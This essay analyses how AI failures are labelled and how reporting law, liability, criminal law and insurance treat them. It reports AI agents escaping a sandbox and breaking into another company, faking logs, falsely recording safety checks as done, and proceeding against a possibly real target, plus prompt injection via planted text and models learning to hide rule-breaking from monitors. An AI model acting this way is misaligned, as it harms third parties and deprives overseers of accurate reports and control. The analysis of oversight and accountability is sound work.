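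Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. Their developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches include cyberattacks and the escape of a model's weights, whether a thief or the model itself copied them. A developer therefore doesn't need to know which of these happened before it reports. The July break-in would probably have qualified as a cyberattack, but Article 55 applies to models on the EU market and may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of it.

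The American laws focus more on the model's conduct. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways.

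| Incident | Harm required | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | Nothing about the model's behaviour |
| A catastrophic risk that becomes real | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | The model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or acted without human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be a serious crime if a human did it |
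| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Someone must judge that control was lost, a term neither law defines |
| A model that deceives its developer | None | The model used "deceptive techniques" to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm.

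Suppose a model invents a drug dose and a patient dies. If the AI Act covers the model, its developer must report the death. In California or New York, the developer would have to report it only if inventing the dose counted as a loss of control, and that term is a poor fit for a model that answered the question it was asked. The case for a report there would be much stronger if the patient had died because an agent ignored an order to stop, even though the harm would be the same.

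The label matters most for deception, because deception can be reportable even when no one is hurt. Neither law defines "deceptive techniques". Suppose a coding agent tells its developer that it ran a safety check when it didn't. Under Park and colleagues' broad definition, this could count as deception if the agent habitually makes such claims because they earned good scores. Ward's stricter definition requires that the agent intended to influence the developer. The words "to subvert" suggest that the laws require a purpose too, so the developer may have to decide what its model was trying to do before it knows whether it must report the incident.

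SB 53's exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas ExploitGym, the evaluation OpenAI was running, measures hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. A better reason for not reporting is that the law requires a report of deception only if the deception also shows a materially higher risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. It was hard to judge on 10 August whether this condition was met, because METR did not publish its findings about agents faking their logs until 26 August.

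The class can also affect when a report is due. California gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. New York gives them 72 hours from determining that one has occurred, or from learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it has. Both require a warning within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Anthropic took 41 days to move from calling its incidents mainly operational to calling them misalignment. A developer in a similar position could argue in California that it hadn't yet discovered a deception. That would be harder to argue under New York's wording, because the developer might have had grounds for a reasonable belief weeks before it settled on a label.

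New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But outsiders will have trouble checking how companies apply the definitions. New York exempts incident reports from public records requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and so does California, according to CalMatters (2025). California will start publishing yearly summaries in 2027, and New York in 2028. A report must explain why the incident qualifies, but a developer that decides an incident doesn't qualify has no report to file, so regulators may never see its reasoning.

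In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). It proposed that developers monitor for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This wording would avoid most of the argument over how to classify a failure, because it covers what a model does to another company's systems, whatever the reason. It would still not cover an agent that hides its work from its own developer.

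California has since moved towards stricter rules. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to draft safety rules, including a "kill switch" from a bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The same month, he signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent safety assessments (Manteca Bulletin, *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks*). On 18 November, the state released its next steps on mandatory standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). How officials sort incident reports could matter as much as any new rule. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

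### Who pays for the damage?

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent how to wire the replacement lamp. The agent gives a dangerous instruction, and the resulting fire does $50,000 of damage to the customer's home. The agent may have had no manual and invented the instruction. A vandal may have planted the instruction in a product review that the agent read. Or the agent may have skipped a required check of the manual and recorded the check as done.

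To win a negligence claim, the customer must show that the shop or its supplier owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the fire. The American judge Learned Hand gave a rough test in 1947. A person who omits a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. If the shop has a 1% chance each year of causing such a fire, P × L is $500. Software that lets the agent give only wiring instructions copied from the manual might cost $200 a year, so leaving it out would be careless. Courts rarely do this sum, but it shows why the model's motive isn't directly relevant. That software would have prevented the fire whatever the agent's motive.

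The class still affects what people could have foreseen. A third party's deliberate act can break the legal link between carelessness and harm, so the supplier might blame the vandal. That argument weakens as attacks become more predictable, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has publicly warned about prompt injection. For the skipped check, a court would want to know whether anyone at the supplier had previously seen the agent report work it hadn't done.

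Under strict product liability, the customer has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In many states, a customer who claims that the design was defective must also show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which makes the case similar to a negligence claim.

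The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements and the product's ability to keep learning. The directive's introductory text says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability just by showing that its model acquired an aim nobody gave it.

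An attack doesn't reduce what the customer can recover either. If a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage, the manufacturer owes the full amount and can try to recover some of it from the third party. This fits Avizienis and colleagues' taxonomy, in which an external fault does harm only because of an internal vulnerability. The customer still has to show that the vulnerability was a defect, and a court may not expect an agent to resist every possible injection.

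The customer might not have to prove whether misalignment, incompetence or an attack caused the failure. A court can order the supplier to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the supplier doesn't comply. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the customer shows that a defect is likely.

The class could still affect liability through one of the supplier's defences. In most cases, a manufacturer isn't liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time made the defect impossible to discover, although member states may restrict this defence. Ordinary testing would reveal that an agent often invents wiring instructions. A disposition that appears only when the agent detects no sign of a test would be much harder to find, so the supplier of a seriously misaligned model might have a better defence than the supplier of an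 incompetent one.

Bad advice may also not count as a defect at all. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product, and the revised directive does not cover information. The supplier of the shop's agent could argue that a wiring instruction is information too. The customer could answer that the software that produced the instruction is a product, and an unsafe one. The outcome may depend on how courts distinguish a program from its output.

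Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property they don't use solely for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. The shop therefore couldn't use it to recover the $360 it overpaid for the lamp. Whether it could recover the money another way would depend mainly on its contract with the supplier.

### Whose intention counts when an agent breaks in?

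Computer-crime laws generally require a guilty state of mind. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who "intentionally" enters a computer without authorisation. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, the offender must intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so a prosecutor has to prove that a human or a company had the intent.

OpenAI's staff wanted their agents to attack the test's own targets, but no one has shown that anybody wanted them to attack Hugging Face. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risks, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the US Act. In that case, though, someone in the foreign government would have intended the break-in.

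In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread between computers and crashed many of them. He had not meant to do such damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the government only had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access. With the Hugging Face agents, no human seems to have intended even the access.

Recklessness may not be enough, because under the US Act it doesn't replace the intention to enter a computer. It can make a crime more serious when someone has intentionally entered a computer and then recklessly caused damage. A developer might still find it harder to plead ignorance as incidents accumulate. In AISI's tests, agents acted outside the intended scope in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. At that rate, a developer that ran 50 independent tests would have about a 98.6% chance of at least one such action. The law sometimes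 treats people as having intended a result they knew was practically certain, but applying that rule to one unforeseen computer among millions would stretch it considerably.

If an outsider hijacks an agent with hidden text and makes it steal data, the outsider is an obvious criminal defendant. If the agent breaks into a system without any such instruction, it may have behaved worse, but no human may have had the intention that the crime requires. The victim can still sue for negligence.

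SB 53 avoids the problem by defining catastrophic risk to include conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. But murder and theft depend on what the person knew and wanted. If an agent takes money because it thinks it is in a simulation, someone applying the definition has to decide whether the hypothetical human thought so too. The disputes over what Mythos 5 believed could then become legal disputes.

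### What would insurance cover?

The class can matter more for insurance than under liability law. A cyber policy typically covers losses after a security failure, such as a break-in. A professional liability policy, also called errors and omissions cover, pays when a client claims that the policyholder did its work badly. Both often exclude physical damage, so the lamp fire would more likely come under the shop's general liability policy, whichever of the three causes it had.

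The cause matters more when the loss is purely financial. If the agent overpays because it misread an order, no security failure has occurred. Instructions hidden in white text in an email might count as one, but the insurer could object that nobody entered the shop's systems and that the agent had permission to make payments. Policies against payment fraud often cover losses when a criminal tricks an employee into sending money, but the agent isn't an employee. Professional policies usually exclude dishonesty by the people they insure, and it isn't clear whether an agent's hiding a shortcut should count as anybody's dishonesty.

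Some insurers now avoid these questions by excluding AI from coverage. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for professional policies that covers any actual or alleged use of AI. If the shop's policy contains such an exclusion, finding the exact cause of the failure won't get the claim paid.

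Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when a model performs worse than expected. For example, it might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Such a policy suits confabulation fairly well, because the insurer can measure an error rate without knowing why the model erred. It is less useful for rare deception, because a single incident could cause a large loss without noticeably lowering the model's average accuracy.

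The table shows how all these rules apply to the fire, assuming that the relevant developers are large enough to be covered by the American laws and, for the product liability row, that the customer lives in the EU.

| Rule | Invented instruction | Planted instruction | Skipped and concealed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act report | Only if the Act covers the system or model and the damage is serious | Same | Same |
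| California or New York report | No | No | Almost certainly not, because the agent deceived the shop and not its developer |
| Negligence | Did anyone test for invented instructions? | Was the attack foreseeable, and did anyone omit a reasonable defence? | Had anyone seen the agent report checks it hadn't made? |
| Revised EU directive | The supplier pays if a court finds the software defective | Same, and the vandal's part doesn't reduce the amount | Same, and the agent's motive doesn't matter |
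| Criminal law | Probably no crime | The vandal may be guilty | Probably no crime by a human |
| Insurance for the fire | General liability, unless it excludes AI | Same | Same |
| Insurance if the loss were only money | Professional liability | Cyber or professional liability, with a likely dispute | Professional liability, with a possible dispute over dishonesty |

For this fire, the class mostly affects what the customer has to prove and whom else the supplier can pursue. It has little effect on whether anyone must report the fire.

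### Who should investigate?

A company's own label is a weak basis for any of these decisions, because first readings have been wrong in both directions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that in published research, closer investigation of worrying behaviour has usually turned up a benign explanation. The verdict on the Claude incidents started mild and became harsher.

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, METR published a proposal for outside investigations, dated 28 July in METR's *Updates* (2026). METR proposes that companies track incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead, or at least review in depth, the investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder describes two sets of questions for investigators. Some concern the behaviour itself, such as whether agents colluded, tried to deceive people or would have done something worse in other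 circumstances. The others concern whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the company's planned fixes would address it.

METR asks for four kinds of access:

- the ability to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour
- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
- interviews with staff
- the ability to search the training data with automated classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training

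For the most thorough investigations, METR would also like models to be retrained without parts of their training data, to find out which parts caused the behaviour. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thinks a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

The inquiry at OpenAI was narrower. METR and OpenAI settled on seven questions on 29 July, one day after the proposal, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). The investigators couldn't run the main model. They could say a lot about the agents but little about the company because, Mission Local reports, they agreed not to examine how far OpenAI's security had failed or how well the company had investigated and repaired the problem.

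Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's own report omitted the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents. The prompt would help outsiders judge whether the instructions were partly at fault. METR found that agents had been told to use only the named flaw, which partly answers that question, but readers can't check the wording themselves.

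A reader of METR's report *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on LessWrong praised the researchers and criticised OpenAI's terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has after a plane crash, imposed by law if companies refuse. The NTSB can compel evidence. Manufacturers help it establish the facts but don't write its conclusions. US law also bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, so that investigations into causes don't become trials over compensation.

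The AI Act already has one useful rule for preserving evidence. After a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system may not alter it in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. OpenAI's decision to lock away its main model may have been a sensible precaution, but if a rule had required a sealed copy for investigators, they could still have run the most useful experiments.

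### Slips, recklessness and just culture

Aviation regulators have long had to decide which mistakes to punish. Pilots who expect a penalty for every error have a reason to hide their errors, which makes it harder for others to learn from them. Under the American reporting system run by NASA, a pilot who reports a violation within ten days can therefore usually avoid a penalty if the violation was inadvertent and involved neither a crime nor an accident. The term for this approach in EU aviation law is "just culture", which protects staff whose decisions were in keeping with their training and experience but doesn't tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

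Hospitals often use a version by the engineer and lawyer David Marx, which separates three kinds of conduct. Someone who makes a slip gets support. Someone who drifts into a risky habit without seeing the danger gets coaching. Someone who consciously disregards a serious and unjustifiable risk may face discipline.

Anthropic used the word "reckless" for several of its models, but Marx's scheme would not put them all in the same class. Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission and mostly held back when told otherwise, which resembles a risky habit. Mythos 5 is closer to recklessness, at least in the replay where it recognised that its target might be real and went ahead anyway.

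The psychologist James Reason recommended a substitution test for such cases, in which investigators consider whether another person with similar training would have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, blaming the individual achieves little, and the situation probably needs to change. With people, this is a thought experiment, but investigators can run the test on models. Opus 5 always held back when put in Mythos 5's place, which suggests that the fault lay partly in Mythos 5. It almost never held back in the internal research model's place, which points more towards the situation. The test is weaker when the models come from one company, since similar training may have given them the same flaw.

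Software companies often hold blameless reviews, in which participants start by assuming that the people involved meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew. That assumption is reasonable for the OpenAI staff who traced a security alert to the message board in June and saw no need to stop the run. Investigators can't extend it to the agents, because they are trying to find out whether the agents meant well. Just culture protects individual workers so that organisations can learn, but it doesn't excuse the company, which a court can still hold responsible.

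Retraining a model may affect reporting in much the same way as punishment, although it isn't punishment. If a developer trains against every chain of thought that admits to breaking a rule, the model may learn to break the rule without writing the admission. Anthropic's monitor was able to catch the internal research model's break-in because of the model's written reasoning.

### Which label would a developer prefer?

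A developer has some reason to prefer almost any label, depending on the audience. Calling a failure an attack, for example, shifts part of the blame to an outsider. The RAISE Act expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm. In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Berman and Oberfield (2025) interpret New York's approach as allowing companies to report an incident while hedging about what was within their control.

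Calling an incident an "operational failure" suggests that the product is sound and that the company can fix the problem quickly. "Capability failure" is also a relatively safe label for the company, because an unintentional error by a model doesn't count as deceiving its developer under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But either label can lead people to ask why nobody tested the system properly.

The label "misalignment" can also help a company, even though it sounds like the worst admission, because the company can present the incident as an unsolved scientific problem that the whole industry faces. The Next Web cites the journalist Pranav Dixit's cynical reading that OpenAI gets to say its unreleased models are frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. This reading may be unfair, since OpenAI also admitted to missed warnings and weak safeguards.

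These incentives alone don't seem to determine which label a company uses. Anthropic replaced a comfortable label with a less comfortable one, and OpenAI did much the same. But both had already disclosed their incidents, and a company that never discloses an incident doesn't have to label it. KQED notes that other developers' silence doesn't mean nothing similar has happened to them.

A misleading label can also create legal trouble. SB 53 and the RAISE Act forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. That exception should usually protect a company that honestly revises its classification of a failure, but it might not protect one that publicly blames a configuration error while its own researchers have evidence of deception by the model.

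Customers and regulators rarely have the evidence to challenge a label. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observes that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, the company that caused the harm held the main record and reviewed it only after an outside event prompted it to. The firm advises businesses that use AI agents to keep logs that let them recognise an incident themselves, and to require notification in their contracts. It also thinks businesses shouldn't draw too narrow a lesson from Anthropic's distinction between operational and alignment failures, since they need containment in either case.

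Government investigators can demand the records. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also compel companies to hand over documents and give testimony.

The FTC enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under that law, deception concerns what a company tells consumers, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. It could therefore bring a case over a safety claim without establishing whether the model was mistaken, hijacked or misaligned. It would still need to know what the company knew about its model when the company made the claim.
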